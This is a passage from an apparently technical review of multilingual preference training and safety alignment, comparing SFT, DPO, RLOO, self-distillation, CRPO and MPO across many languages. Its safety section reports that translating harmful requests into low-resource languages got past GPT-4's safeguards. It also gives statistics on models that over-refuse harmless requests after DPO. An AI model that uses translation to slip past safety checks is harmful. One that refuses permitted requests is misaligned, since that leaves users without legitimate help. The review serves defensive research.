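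On-policy training seems to matter. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a control in which the student learned by SFT from the teacher's successful answers to programming problems. The student learned the task less well and forgot more than with on-policy self-distillation, even though the teacher was the same model with the same extra information.

Later results are less favourable. Zhu, An and colleagues (*Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, 2026) trained four models on tool use and three scientific subjects, all in English. The table gives average accuracy on these four tasks, then the average on five general tests before and after training on tool use.

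| Model | New tasks, SFT | New tasks, self-distillation | General, before | General, SFT | General, self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 68.9 | 63.7 | 64.4 | 59.7 | 61.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | 71.9 | 63.5 | 62.0 | 57.0 | 60.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.5 | 41.4 | 66.0 | 64.0 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 71.2 | 69.0 | 63.6 | 60.8 | 59.1 |

Self-distillation caused less forgetting than SFT in three of the four models, but it was less effective at teaching the new tasks in all four. Llama's average on the new tasks fell below its original 48.0. Low forgetting is therefore a good result only if the model also learns the new tasks. The same caution applies to DPO on EuroEval, where Tiny Aya's performance changed little.

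Zhu and colleagues propose a compromise that replaces the student's answer with the reference answer. The student still learns from the teacher's full set of probabilities at each position instead of one correct word. This method beat SFT on the new tasks by 0.6 to 1.8 points on average and caused slightly less forgetting. With a translated dataset, the student could still learn more idiomatic alternatives from the teacher's probabilities, but it would again be training on translated text.

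*Crosslingual On-Policy Self-Distillation for Multilingual Reasoning* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied on-policy self-distillation to mathematics in 17 African languages, including Swahili, Wolof and Yoruba. The student received each problem in the African language. The teacher also received the English original and an English solution, so nobody had to translate the solutions. The team used only 500 English problems.

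A problem counted as solved if at least one of 12 attempts was correct. Training with a teacher raised the average share of problems solved from 9.1% to 15.5% for Qwen3 1.7B, from 19.2% to 20.6% for Qwen3 4B and from 19.4% to 23.6% for Qwen3 8B. GRPO with a reward for correct final answers changed the averages by 0.2 percentage points or less. GRPO learns from differences in reward between attempts, so it has little to learn from when nearly every answer is wrong, whereas the teacher still provides a signal at every token.

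Part of the gain came from finishing more answers in the required format, and the share of such answers rose and fell with accuracy during training. The comparison may also have put GRPO at a disadvantage, because it trained with answers of up to 16,000 tokens but the test cut answers off at about 4,000. Self-distillation trained with a limit of about 2,000. The two larger models peaked after a few updates and then declined, which Liu and colleagues link to the teacher's weakness in these languages. They didn't compare self-distillation with SFT or DPO.

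### What each method costs

Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, and learning from it takes about four more. The table uses these figures to roughly estimate the computation for CroCo's models, with 9 billion parameters for EuroLLM, 8 billion for the reward model and 27 billion for the translation model. The estimates assume that all answers are equally long and ignore the prompts. One unit is the computation needed to train EuroLLM on one answer by SFT.

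| Work per prompt | Translated SFT | Best-answer SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating the reference answer | 2.0 | – | – |
| Sampling 64 answers | – | 21.3 | 21.3 |
| Scoring 64 answers | – | 19.0 | 19.0 |
| Training | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| Total | 3.0 | 41.3 | 43.0 |

DPO's training step takes more compute than SFT's because it processes two answers and runs the reference model on both. But sampling and scoring account for over 90% of the total compute, so the whole DPO process takes only about 4% more than best-answer SFT. With five samples instead of 64, DPO's total would fall to about six units.

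With the resources DPO requires, a developer could run SFT on about 14 times as many translated answers. In CroCo, this would probably have made the results worse, since SFT on more translated answers led to larger losses. The extra data might help if the answers were better or the learning rate were lower.

On-policy self-distillation falls between SFT and preference training. It needs one sampled answer per prompt and no reward model. Shenfeld and colleagues estimate that it takes about 2.5 times the compute and four times the training time of SFT.

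Tiny Aya's SFT finished within a day on 16 GPUs, using at most 384 GPU-hours for each version of the model. This excludes the compute used to generate the FusioN answers, each of which required four responses from much larger models. However, FusioN answers can be reused to train any number of models, whereas on-policy answers have to be sampled again for each new one. CroCo's experiments took about 8,000 GPU-hours in total.

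## Gains in high-, medium- and low-resource languages

A developer with a fixed budget has to decide which languages to include in the preference data and how much to rely on gains spreading to the others. Dang and colleagues tested the effect of this choice by varying the mix of languages while keeping the model and training methods the same.

### How many languages the data should cover

The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which each version of Aya 23 8B beat the original model, with the lead (wins minus losses) in parentheses. The last two columns cover only the languages missing from the training prompts, 22 for the English-only set and 18 for the five-language set.

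| Training prompts | DPO, all 23 | RLOO, all 23 | DPO, not trained on | RLOO, not trained on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000, English only | 43.3 (+2.7) | 46.4 (+7.5) | 42.9 (+2.0) | 46.3 (+7.3) |
| 50,000, five languages | 43.8 (+4.7) | 54.4 (+18.6) | 43.3 (+3.8) | 54.9 (+19.4) |
| 50,000, 23 languages | 47.0 (+9.9) | 54.0 (+16.0) | – | – |
| 230,000, 23 languages | 50.2 (+11.2) | 53.4 (+16.4) | – | – |

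With RLOO, replacing English-only prompts with the same number of prompts in five languages raised the lead in languages not in the data from 7.3 to 19.4 points. The two figures cover slightly different sets of languages, but four extra languages out of 22 can't account for a 12-point difference. With DPO, the lead rose only from 2.0 to 3.8 points, which could be due to chance.

The languages in the five-language set gained no more than the others. The averages imply that the RLOO model led by about 13 points in Vietnamese, German, Turkish and Portuguese, compared with 19 in the languages it never trained on. For DPO, both figures were about 4 points. Training on the extra languages therefore seems to have taught the model something about good answers that applies across languages. A model trained only in English may learn habits that depend on the text being in English, and adding a few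 languages may make this less likely, though the experiment doesn't test this explanation.

Spreading the 50,000 prompts over all 23 languages did not help RLOO further, but it doubled DPO's lead. In summarisation tests in 15 languages, wider coverage helped RLOO much more. Its lead over the original model was 22.2 points after English-only training, 34.9 with five languages and 45.4 with 23. DPO's leads for the same three training sets were 10.9, 7.1 and 12.1 points.

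Using 230,000 prompts instead of 50,000 barely improved RLOO. DPO's win rate on open-ended prompts rose by 3.2 points, but its loss rate also rose, so its lead grew by only 1.3 points. DPO gained more in summarisation, where its lead rose from 12.1 to 19.2 points.

Dang and colleagues conclude that aligning multilingual models requires multilingual preference data. Their results support using data in languages besides English, but they don't show that every language needs its own data, since five languages were enough for most of RLOO's gain on open-ended prompts.

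### Differences between the 23 languages

The next table gives the lead over the original model in each language after training on 230,000 prompts, in order of the DPO result.

| Language | DPO | RLOO | Language | DPO | RLOO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | +26.5 | +18.0 | Polish | +11.0 | +10.5 |
| Hindi | +25.5 | +36.0 | German | +10.0 | +18.5 |
| Romanian | +24.5 | +19.0 | Portuguese | +9.0 | +20.0 |
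| Japanese | +21.5 | +27.5 | Turkish | +8.0 | +19.0 |
| Vietnamese | +19.5 | +23.5 | Hebrew | +7.5 | +20.0 |
| Indonesian | +18.0 | +8.5 | French | +4.0 | +7.0 |
| Korean | +14.5 | +10.5 | Chinese | +3.0 | +11.0 |
| Persian | +13.5 | +24.0 | Greek | +2.5 | +8.0 |
| Dutch | +12.5 | +8.0 | Czech | +1.5 | +23.0 |
| Arabic | +12.0 | +11.5 | Russian | +1.0 | +9.0 |
| Italian | +12.0 | +12.0 | Spanish | −10.5 | +19.0 |
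| Ukrainian | +12.0 | +14.0 | | | |

Only the DPO results from English down to Persian exceed the sampling error of about 13 points. Spanish was the only language in which DPO did worse than the original model. RLOO gained 19 points there from the same prompts, so Spanish itself does not seem to prevent improvement.

If preference training helped every language equally, sampling error alone would give the 23 results a standard deviation of about 6.6 points. The DPO leads have a standard deviation of 8.9, so some of the differences between languages are probably real. The RLOO leads have a standard deviation of 7.4, barely more than chance would produce. Hindi stands out most clearly from the other languages, with a very large gain from both methods.

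On Joshi and colleagues' scale, 18 of the 23 languages are high-resource, five (Greek, Hebrew, Indonesian, Romanian and Ukrainian) are medium-resource, and none is low-resource. DPO's average lead was 10.8 points in the high-resource languages and 12.9 in the medium-resource ones, while RLOO's was 17.1 and 13.9 respectively. Within this range, the amount of data available for a language doesn't predict how much it gains.

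Preference training accounts for only part of Aya's advantage over other models. The original Aya 23 8B already led Llama 3 8B by an average of 37.2 points across the 23 languages, and preference training with RLOO increased that lead to 48.4 points. In English, however, the RLOO version trailed Llama 3 8B by 21.5 points.

### Knowledge and mathematics scores

Tuning a model towards preferred answers can weaken its other abilities, a loss that researchers call an alignment tax. Dang and colleagues found little sign of this. On the translated MMLU knowledge test, neither DPO nor RLOO changed the score by more than 0.6 points in any of 15 languages. The average score on three common-sense tests was 67.6% for the original model, 67.7% after DPO and 67.8% after RLOO.

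Mathematics scores changed more, although the average over seven languages fell by only 0.5 points with DPO and 1.5 with RLOO. The RLOO model's Spanish score fell from 45.2% to 38.4%, or 17 fewer problems out of 250, and the DPO model's Japanese score fell from 12.8% to 8.4%. The DPO model gained 2.4 points in French and Chinese. The changes are uneven enough that chance could explain many of them, but a developer who cares about mathematics in one language should check the score in that language and not rely on the average.

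Preference training changed how the model answers far more than its knowledge, so it is unlikely to make up for a model's lack of basic knowledge in a language.

### Interference between languages

Training on one language can also make another worse, which researchers call negative interference. Suppose g_A and g_B are the gradients of the loss in languages A and B. After a small training step of size η on language A, the loss in B is approximately

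$$\mathcal{L}_B(\theta - \eta\, g_A) \approx \mathcal{L}_B(\theta) - \eta\; g_A \cdot g_B$$

If the product of the two gradients is positive, learning A also helps B. If it is negative, the loss in B rises.

Averaging the gradients doesn't always lower the loss in every language. In a model with two parameters, let the gradient be (1, 4) for English and (1, −1) for Hindi. Their average is (1, 1.5), whose second component is positive because the English gradient is larger there. The average's dot product with the English gradient is 7, so a small gradient descent step using the average lowers the English loss. Its dot product with the Hindi gradient is −0.5, so the same step raises the Hindi loss.

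*CONGRAD* (2025) describes a method that filters out training examples whose gradients conflict across languages. The model judges its own answers to make the preference pairs, and the filter selects examples once per training round. The method compresses the gradients to fit them in memory, which makes the filtering less accurate. Results were strong in ten languages with fairly balanced amounts of data. It is still unclear whether the method works when one language has very little data and is therefore most likely to be outweighed by the others.

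Dang and colleagues attribute the drop in DPO's English win rate to interference, but the number of English prompts fell at the same time.

| English prompts | Prompts in other languages | DPO lead in English | RLOO lead in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 0 | +18.5 | +9.0 |
| 10,000 | 40,000 | +22.0 | +25.0 |
| about 2,200 | about 47,800 | +8.0 | +16.0 |
| 10,000 | 220,000 | +26.5 | +18.0 |

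Comparing the second and fourth rows is a fairer test of interference, because both have 10,000 English prompts. DPO's English lead rose from 22.0 to 26.5 points with the addition of 180,000 prompts in 18 more languages, so the low result in the third row more likely reflects the loss of English data, or chance, than interference. RLOO's lead fell from 25.0 to 18.0 points, but that drop is within sampling error, and the larger RLOO run began to degrade after half an epoch.

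Strong interference in English is therefore unlikely in this experiment, though a test on 200 prompts could miss moderate interference. The experiment can't show whether smaller languages do worse, because all 23 languages have plenty of text and the mixed sets gave each one the same number of prompts.

### Translated pairs in Swahili and Bengali

Lee and colleagues tested languages with less data. For each of five languages, they trained three base models on translated preference pairs combined with the English originals. Swahili is low-resource, and Bengali counts as medium or low depending on the classification.

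The table compares CRPO, which ranks good and bad answers in both languages, with ordinary DPO plus an SFT loss. The figures are length-controlled win rates against a model trained only with SFT, so a score below 50 means preference training did worse than SFT alone.

| Language | Llama 2 7B, DPO | Llama 2 7B, CRPO | Llama 3 8B, DPO | Llama 3 8B, CRPO | Mistral 7B, DPO | Mistral 7B, CRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
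| Chinese | 57.8 | 64.2 | 60.2 | 62.5 | 55.7 | 62.8 |
| Indonesian | 57.9 | 63.8 | 59.2 | 68.0 | 56.0 | 66.8 |
| Korean | 54.3 | 63.0 | 65.0 | 68.5 | 51.5 | 62.9 |
| Swahili | 38.6 | 44.1 | 46.2 | 61.8 | 28.0 | 50.8 |
| Bengali | 34.9 | 37.5 | 34.8 | 53.9 | 24.6 | 48.7 |

With all three models, DPO beat SFT in Chinese, Indonesian and Korean but lost to it in Swahili and Bengali. The test has 805 prompts per language, so the sampling error is about ±3.5 percentage points. Only the Korean result for Mistral and perhaps the Swahili result for Llama 3 are close enough to a 50% win rate that chance could explain them.

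CRPO turned both losses into wins with Llama 3. With Mistral, performance returned to roughly the SFT level. With Llama 2, CRPO recovered about half of the loss in Swahili and very little in Bengali, so preference training can still hurt performance in some low-resource languages even with this method.

DPO appeared to do less harm in Swahili when Lee and colleagues used a separate reward model, Skywork, to score answers to held-out prompts in four of the languages. With Mistral, the DPO model's Swahili answers scored 0.9 points below the SFT model's. With Llama 2 the two were almost equal, and with Llama 3 the DPO model scored 0.3 points higher. CRPO scored higher than SFT with all three models, including Llama 2, where SFT had done better with GPT-5 as the judge. CRPO beat DPO in Swahili under both judges.

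Some of the difficulty may come from models replying in the wrong language. CRPO usually ranks a good English answer to a Swahili prompt above a bad Swahili one. When the team reversed this order for Llama 3, putting more weight on replying in the right language, the win rate in Swahili rose from 61.9% to 67.4%, while the results in Bengali and Korean fell slightly or stayed the same.

That can't be the whole explanation, however. CLO, which trains directly against English replies, did better than DPO in Swahili with Llama 2 and Mistral but worse in Bengali with the same two models. It did worse than SFT in both languages with every model.

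### Pairs from the model's own answers in four smaller languages

Zhang and colleagues had better results in Galician, Irish, Maltese and Welsh. They trained EuroLLM-9B on each language separately, using CroCo's pairs of the model's own high- and low-scoring answers. Only the prompts were translated. Galician is medium-resource on Joshi and colleagues' scale, and the other three are low-resource.

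On open-ended prompts, the DPO models beat the original EuroLLM in all four languages, with the largest gains in Galician and Welsh. They also had higher win rates against the original than models trained by SFT, whether on translated answers or on EuroLLM's own best answers. Zhang and colleagues plot these win rates without printing exact figures, so the precise size of the gains is unclear.

Results against the larger Gemma 3 12B were mixed. DPO narrowed the gap in Galician and Maltese, while neither form of SFT did. The trained EuroLLM beat Gemma in Galician when Magistral was the judge.

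M-RewardBench doesn't cover any of the four languages, so the judges' accuracy in them is uncertain. Part of the gains could come from a bias the judges share with the reward model.

EuroLLM is also a favourable starting point because its developers built it for the official languages of the European Union, including Irish and Maltese, and it had already been post-trained. A language with little data on the web can still be well represented in a particular model.

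### Adapting to a language with 100 pairs

Lin and colleagues trained Gemma 3 270M on four Romance languages, then used 100 pairs per language to adapt it to languages outside that group, including Malayalam and Kannada, which are spoken in southern India. The figures are win rates against the untrained model, as judged by a reward model.

| Target language | DPO on target only | Multitask, then DPO | Meta-learning, then DPO |
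|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 53.7 | 61.1 | 75.4 |
| Slovak | 64.0 | 70.0 | 79.7 |
| Indonesian | 49.0 | 63.6 | 76.9 |
| Malayalam | 54.0 | 57.3 | 65.0 |
| Kannada | 59.3 | 57.4 | 78.4 |

Meta-learning did best in every language. Ordinary multitask training on the Romance languages helped in Arabic, Slovak and Indonesian, but made no clear difference in Malayalam or Kannada. Meta-learning beat multitask training by 21 points in Kannada, the largest gap in the table.

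The gains are limited evidence that the answers are useful. A 270-million-parameter model writes poorly in most languages, so the untrained baseline is easy to beat. The judge was also trained on ChatGPT's rankings, so a Kannada speaker might still find the answers unusable despite the 78% win rate.

With BLOOM 7.1B, the same comparison gave much smaller differences in three Romance languages. Meta-learning scored 59.9% in French, 55.9% in Catalan and 62.8% in Romanian, between 1.4 and 4.6 points above multitask training. Meta-training on a group of distant languages (Chinese, Bengali, Malayalam and Kannada) again helped in French, although BLOOM already handles French well.

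### Weak ability in the language

The losses in Swahili and Bengali have several possible causes. The simplest is that the models were too weak in both languages. Preference training can make good answers more likely only if the model can produce them.

The comparison between base models supports this, since all three trained on the same translated pairs. With CRPO, Llama 3 scored 61.8% in Swahili, Mistral 50.8% and Llama 2 44.1%. The same trained models ranked in the same order on a Swahili reading test, scoring 49.2%, 34.8% and 29.2%, where guessing gives 25%. With only three models, the matching order could be a coincidence, and the models differ in more than their Swahili ability.

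After ordinary DPO, Llama 2 scored 25% to 26% on a multiple-choice knowledge test in Indonesian, Korean and Swahili, which is close to guessing. Yet DPO improved its open-ended answers in Indonesian and Korean and made them worse in Swahili. Near-chance scores on multiple-choice tests therefore don't reliably predict that DPO will harm open-ended answers. Fluency, which these tests barely measure, may matter more.

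In *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, Chen and Jumelet (2026) tested models' grammar in 101 languages, a measure closer to fluency. They used pairs of sentences that differ in one inflection, such as a verb that agrees with its subject and one that doesn't, and checked whether each model gave the correct sentence a higher probability. The table averages results for the largest model from each of six families, before and after post-training, and groups languages by how much text they have in CommonCrawl. The last column shows how much of the models' margin above the 50% guessing level was lost after post-training.

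| Text available | Languages | Before | After | Share of margin lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 7 | 97.9 | 94.5 | 7% |
| High | 38 | 93.9 | 89.9 | 9% |
| Medium | 20 | 83.2 | 79.0 | 13% |
| Low or none | 36 | 65.3 | 62.5 | 18% |

Chen and Jumelet conclude that low-resource languages are harmed the most. The lowest-resource group lost the fewest percentage points because the models had little ability in those languages to begin with, but it lost the most relative to that initial ability. The group includes ancient languages such as Gothic, so it is not typical of the languages people want to use with a chatbot.

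The study doesn't isolate the effect of preference training, because post-training also includes SFT. Chen and Jumelet scored the post-trained models in their chat format and the base models on plain text, which may account for part of the drop. The size of the drop also depends heavily on the developer's recipe. Post-training lowered Gemma 4's average from 85.6% to 76.1%, but Qwen 3.5's only from 83.5% to 82.4%. The study still shows that some models have little ability in some languages before post-training. Welsh is in the medium group, where the base models averaged 83%, far above the lowest group.

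The mathematics experiment by Liu and colleagues in 17 African languages supports the same conclusion. GRPO barely changed the results even though the answers could be checked, so unreliable scores were not the cause.

### Reward scores, translation and interference

Unreliable reward scores can't explain the losses in Swahili and Bengali either, because Lee and colleagues took their labels from the English UltraFeedback set and used no reward model to score answers in the target language. Reward errors may limit gains elsewhere, but in the study by Dang and colleagues, the reward model's agreement with GPT-4 Turbo didn't predict the size of RLOO's lead. The lead was about the same in Turkish, where agreement was lowest, as in Portuguese, where it was highest. Neither language is low-resource, so the comparison is little evidence of what happens when a reward model can barely process the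 language it scores.

Poor translation is harder to rule out. Lee and colleagues used GPT-5 to translate all the pairs, and its Bengali may be worse than its Korean. Translation errors can also reverse some preference labels, and the study didn't have people check the Swahili or Bengali pairs. But CRPO did much better than DPO with the same translations, so errors in the data can't be the only cause. The team could measure the effect of these errors by asking native speakers to correct a few hundred Swahili pairs and training the same model on both versions.

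Poor learning in one language may also have hurt English performance in Mistral, the weaker model. DPO trained on English and target-language pairs together. With Mistral, the English win rate against SFT was 63.3% when the target language was Korean and 61.3% with Chinese, but 51.7% with Swahili and 47.7% with Bengali. With Llama 3, it stayed between 56% and 60% for every target language. No run used Swahili or Bengali pairs without English, so the study can't show whether training on English harmed those languages.

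The English results rule out generally bad DPO settings as an explanation. In the Swahili and Bengali runs, DPO beat SFT in English in five of six cases while losing to it in the target language with the same settings.

The contrast with CroCo suggests that the source of the answers also matters. Implicit cross-lingual rewarding, which also builds pairs from a model's own answers, raised Llama 3's win rates in Bengali and Swahili, though from very low levels. A model's own answers contain only wording it can already produce, whereas it may assign almost equally low probabilities to both texts in a translated pair. The studies used different models, languages and opponents, so this remains a hypothesis. Training Llama 3 separately on its own scored Swahili answers and on GPT-5's translated pairs, with the same prompts and SFT opponent, would test it directly.

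## Safety and cultural preferences in synthetic data

A preference label reflects someone's view of what makes a good answer. In synthetic multilingual data, that view usually traces back to English through the prompts, the people who labelled the English pairs, or a model trained on their labels. This matters little for arithmetic but a great deal for questions of custom and for deciding what a model should refuse to do.

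Models' refusals of harmful requests have carried over poorly from English to low-resource languages. In a 2023 test, translating harmful requests into low-resource languages bypassed GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time, compared with under 15% for high-resource languages. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) report these figures in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, a review of 50 studies.

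### Global and local harms

*The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (Aakanksha, Ahmadian et al., 2024) distinguishes global harms, such as encouragement of suicide, which people in any country recognise, from local harms, which people recognise only if they know a particular culture or its history. One of the paper's Filipino prompts asks why the Badjao should not be educated. The Badjao are an indigenous people whom the Philippine education system has left out, so the question repeats a prejudice that a model with little knowledge of the country could miss.

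Paid native speakers wrote about 900 harmful prompts in each of eight languages and marked two thirds of them as global and one third as local. The training experiments used six of the languages: English, French, Spanish, Hindi, Russian and Arabic. For each language, the team took 50 global and 50 local prompts as seeds, and Command R+ rephrased them and wrote alternatives. Command R+ and the 35-billion-parameter Aya 23 then answered the enlarged set, and GPT-4 picked the better answer in each pair. This process produced 5,457 safety pairs from 600 human-written prompts.

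The main training mix adds 30,000 general pairs with prompts from UltraFeedback, so that safety makes up 15% of the data. NLLB translated each general prompt and its chosen answer, Command R+ wrote a second answer directly in the target language, and GPT-4 labelled the pair. GPT-4 preferred the Command R+ answer 56% of the time overall and closer to 70% in most languages. These labels are much less predictive of which answer is a translation than those in the two-model pairs described earlier, where the translated answer lost 91% of the time.

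The team trained an early version of Aya 23 8B in three ways. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers to prompts written by native speakers, as judged separately by GPT-4 and by other native speakers. It then shows the win rate against the starting model on ordinary prompts.

| Training | Harmful (GPT-4) | Harmful (people) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.8 | 56.7 | – |
| SFT on preferred answers | 11.2 | 25.6 | 67.4 |
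| DPO only | 22.3 | 38.3 | 48 |
| SFT, then DPO | 14.4 | 30.5 | 71 |

Most of the safety improvement came from SFT. Adding DPO made the model slightly more harmful by both measures, although the two approaches were about level on a translated version of the safety test, where SFT reduced harm by 56.6% and SFT followed by DPO reduced it by 54.7%. Aakanksha and colleagues prefer the combination because of its higher win rate. That advantage is only 3.6 points on 200 prompts per language, and the combined model had also received an extra round of training.

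DPO without SFT did worst. Other models generated both answers in every pair, and Rafailov and colleagues advise fine-tuning on the chosen answers first in that case.

Native speakers found about twice as much harm as GPT-4 did, so automatic scores alone would have made the model look much safer. Both ranked the four models in the same order, so the improvement is real, but native speakers still judged nearly a third of the answers harmful after SFT and DPO.

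The gains also varied by language. In GPT-4 evaluations, SFT followed by DPO cut harmful answers by 79% in Arabic but by only 32% in French, where answers to local prompts became more harmful. Across all six languages, harmful answers to global prompts fell by 64% and those to local prompts by 60%.

In a further experiment, the team trained on only one kind of harm at a time. Safety training on global prompts alone cut local harm by 59%, which means much of what a model learns about refusing transfers. Surprisingly, training on local prompts alone gave the lowest rates of harmful answers, 7.6% on local prompts and 8.0% on global ones, compared with 10.6% and 12.9% after training on both. The differences were much smaller with SFT alone. GPT-4 was the only judge and may overlook local harms, so the result needs repeating with native speakers as judges before anyone builds a dataset around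 it.

### MPO: matching the English reward gap

*MPO*, short for multilingual reward gap optimization, transfers safety behaviour to other languages from the one in which a model is already safest, normally English. The training data consists of only 100 English pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, each with a safety-related question, a safe answer and an unsafe one, and their Google translations into Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Arabic, Bengali and Swahili.

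The method relies on a quantity called the reward gap. For a pair in language t, it is

$$\text{RG}^t = \frac{1}{|y_w|}\log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \frac{1}{|y_l|}\log \pi(y_l \mid x)$$

or the average log-probability per token of the safe answer minus that of the unsafe one. Unsafe answers tend to be longer than refusals, and dividing by length keeps this from distorting the gap.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the English gap averaged 1.58, so a typical token of a safe answer was about 4.9 times as probable as a typical token of an unsafe one. The Swahili gap was 0.05, a ratio of 1.05. The attack success rate, the share of harmful requests the model failed to refuse, was 9% in English and 57% in Swahili.

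MPO trains the model to make the gap in each target language match the English gap for the same pair:

$$\mathcal{L} = \big(\beta\,\text{RG}^{t}_{\theta} - \text{RG}^{\text{en}}_{\text{ref}}\big)^2 + \big\| h^{\text{en}}_{\theta} - h^{\text{en}}_{\text{ref}} \big\|^2$$

The English gap comes from a frozen copy of the original model. In the second term, h is the model's internal representation of the English prompt, and the penalty keeps h close to its original value to preserve the model's English abilities.

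With β = 1, an English gap of 1.6 and a Swahili gap of 0.1, the first term is 1.5² = 2.25. Training widens the Swahili gap until it reaches 1.6, and narrows it if it overshoots. DPO has no such target, so its loss always rewards a wider margin, even when a bad translation has made the pair meaningless.

The next table gives attack success rates for Llama 3.1 8B on MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful English prompts with human translations. Every method used the same training pairs.

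| Training | English | Chinese | Korean | Arabic | Bengali | Swahili | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.6 | 20.3 | 52.4 | 16.8 | 49.5 | 37.8 | 31.9 |
| SFT | 12.7 | 9.8 | 31.4 | 8.6 | 31.8 | 39.4 | 22.3 |
| DPO | 6.4 | 3.2 | 15.9 | 2.5 | 22.9 | 37.1 | 14.7 |
| MPO | 2.2 | 1.0 | 4.8 | 1.9 | 12.4 | 10.8 | 6.0 |

DPO helped in every language except Swahili, where MPO was the only one of these methods to make a clear difference. With Gemma 2 9B, which was safer to begin with, MPO lowered the average from 11.0% to 6.8%, while DPO lowered it only to 10.6%.

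The English target was essential. With the Arabic gap as the target instead, Llama's average was 17.0%, and with the Swahili gap it was 44.5%, worse than with no training. Leaving out the division by length gave a similar average to the Swahili gap, 45.1%.

Scores for conversation, knowledge and mathematics hardly fell, and scores for multilingual mathematics improved. But these tests contain few harmless questions that sound dangerous, so they wouldn't show whether the model had started refusing too much.

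The case for MPO rests on the assumption that safety rules are universal. This is reasonable for most global harms, but a hundred translated English questions are unlikely to include anything like the question about the Badjao. Some protection against local harms would probably transfer, as it did in the experiment by Aakanksha and colleagues. MultiJail can't measure that transfer, because its prompts are translations too. Lemofouet and colleagues make the same criticism of translated safety benchmarks in general.

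### Refusing harmless requests

A model trained only on harmful requests can lower its loss by refusing everything. In *Safe at the Margins*, Lim, Khoo and colleagues (2025) measured the extent of this over-refusal in Singlish, an English creole spoken in Singapore. They built prompts from Singaporean forum posts. For each unsafe prompt, the chosen answer was a GPT-4o refusal and the rejected answer was the model's own unsafe reply. Each safe prompt had only the model's original answer, so it had no preference pair.

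DPO can't use the safe prompts in that form. Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) can, because it learns from single answers that carry a label, desirable or undesirable. Its loss for one answer is λ − v, where

$$v = \begin{cases} \lambda\,\sigma\big(\beta(r - z_0)\big) & \text{if the answer is desirable} \\ \lambda\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - r)\big) & \text{if it is undesirable} \end{cases}$$

Here r is the same log-ratio that DPO uses, z₀ estimates how far the model has drifted overall, and λ is a weight that can differ between the two labels. Training raises r for good answers and lowers it for bad ones, without comparing two answers to the same prompt.

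The team tested the methods on 12,500 unsafe and 12,500 safe prompts. The starting model was SEA-Lion, a version of Llama 3 8B adapted to Southeast Asian languages.

| Training | Toxic answers to unsafe prompts | Refusals of unsafe prompts | Refusals of safe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5% | 9.3% | 0.2% |
| SFT | 9.8% | 98.5% | 1.2% |
| DPO | 7.4% | 92.7% | 69.4% |
| KTO | 5.5% | 76.5% | 3.4% |
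| SFT, then DPO | 8.1% | 99.4% | 24.0% |
| SFT, then KTO | 8.7% | 99.6% | 1.0% |
| SFT, then KTO without safe prompts | 8.4% | 99.3% | 30.6% |

After DPO alone, the model refused more than two thirds of harmless requests. Among the models that started with SFT, KTO without the safe prompts refused more harmless requests (30.6%) than DPO did (24.0%), which suggests that the missing safe prompts contributed more to these refusals than DPO's loss did. A developer using DPO could add pairs in which a helpful answer to a harmless request is preferred to a refusal. This should have the same effect as including safe prompts in KTO, although the comparison doesn't test it.

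Lim and colleagues claim a 99% reduction in toxicity, and Lemofouet and colleagues repeat the figure. Measured toxicity fell from 50.5% to 8.7%, a reduction of 83%. The figure near 99% is the refusal rate on unsafe prompts, which was 99.6%. Most of the answers still flagged as toxic must therefore be refusals, and the toxicity detector may be reacting to offensive words that the refusals quote.

Training on a safer model's refusals can also make a model less safe. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned three smaller models on answers from OpenAI's o1-mini to 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages. The study used supervised fine-tuning (SFT), but a developer could as easily use such answers as the chosen responses in preference pairs. The table shows the percentage of unsafe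 answers on MultiJail.

| Model | Before | All o1-mini answers | Simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5 | 13.9 | 5.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0 | 21.6 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7 | 8.3 | 4.0 |

Llama's small rise was within the variation between runs, but Qwen and Gemma became clearly less safe. An AI judge classed a third of o1-mini's answers as "boundary" cases, which discuss a sensitive subject carefully instead of declining. The researchers suspect that the small models learned to engage with such subjects without learning where to stop. Removing the boundary cases made Llama and Qwen safer than before training and roughly halved Gemma's loss of safety. School mathematics scores fell with both datasets, and Llama lost about nine points after training on the filtered one. A model trained only on short refusals may also refuse harmless requests, as the Singlish models did.

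### How one country's assumptions enter the pairs

Suppose an English preference set contains the question "How much should I tip in a restaurant?" One answer is to tip 18% to 20% of the bill, and the other is that there's no need to tip. An American annotator marks the first as better, which is right for a diner in Chicago.

A developer now translates the pair into Japanese and keeps the label. Tipping is not customary in Japan, and a waiter may well return the money, so the second answer is now the better one. The label is therefore wrong even though the translation is perfect, and DPO will train the model to recommend a 20% tip to a reader in Tokyo.

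Having the model write new answers in Japanese would not necessarily help, because the labels may still follow English preferences, as in the Christmas Eve example earlier. And if all the sampled answers recommend a tip, no judge can choose one that doesn't. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), the paper on the Community Alignment dataset, reports that models' default answers are generally too alike to reveal how people's preferences differ. Its remedy is to sample a deliberately varied set of candidate answers.

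Countries that share a language can have different customs, so translating preference data into that language doesn't make it fit all of them. For example, Spanish speakers in Madrid and Mexico City tip differently, so a single preference label for a question about tipping can't suit both.

The choice of prompts has a less visible effect. Translations of datasets such as ShareGPT and UltraFeedback keep the subjects of the English originals, so a Hindi version is likely to contain few questions about Indian schools, weddings or courts.

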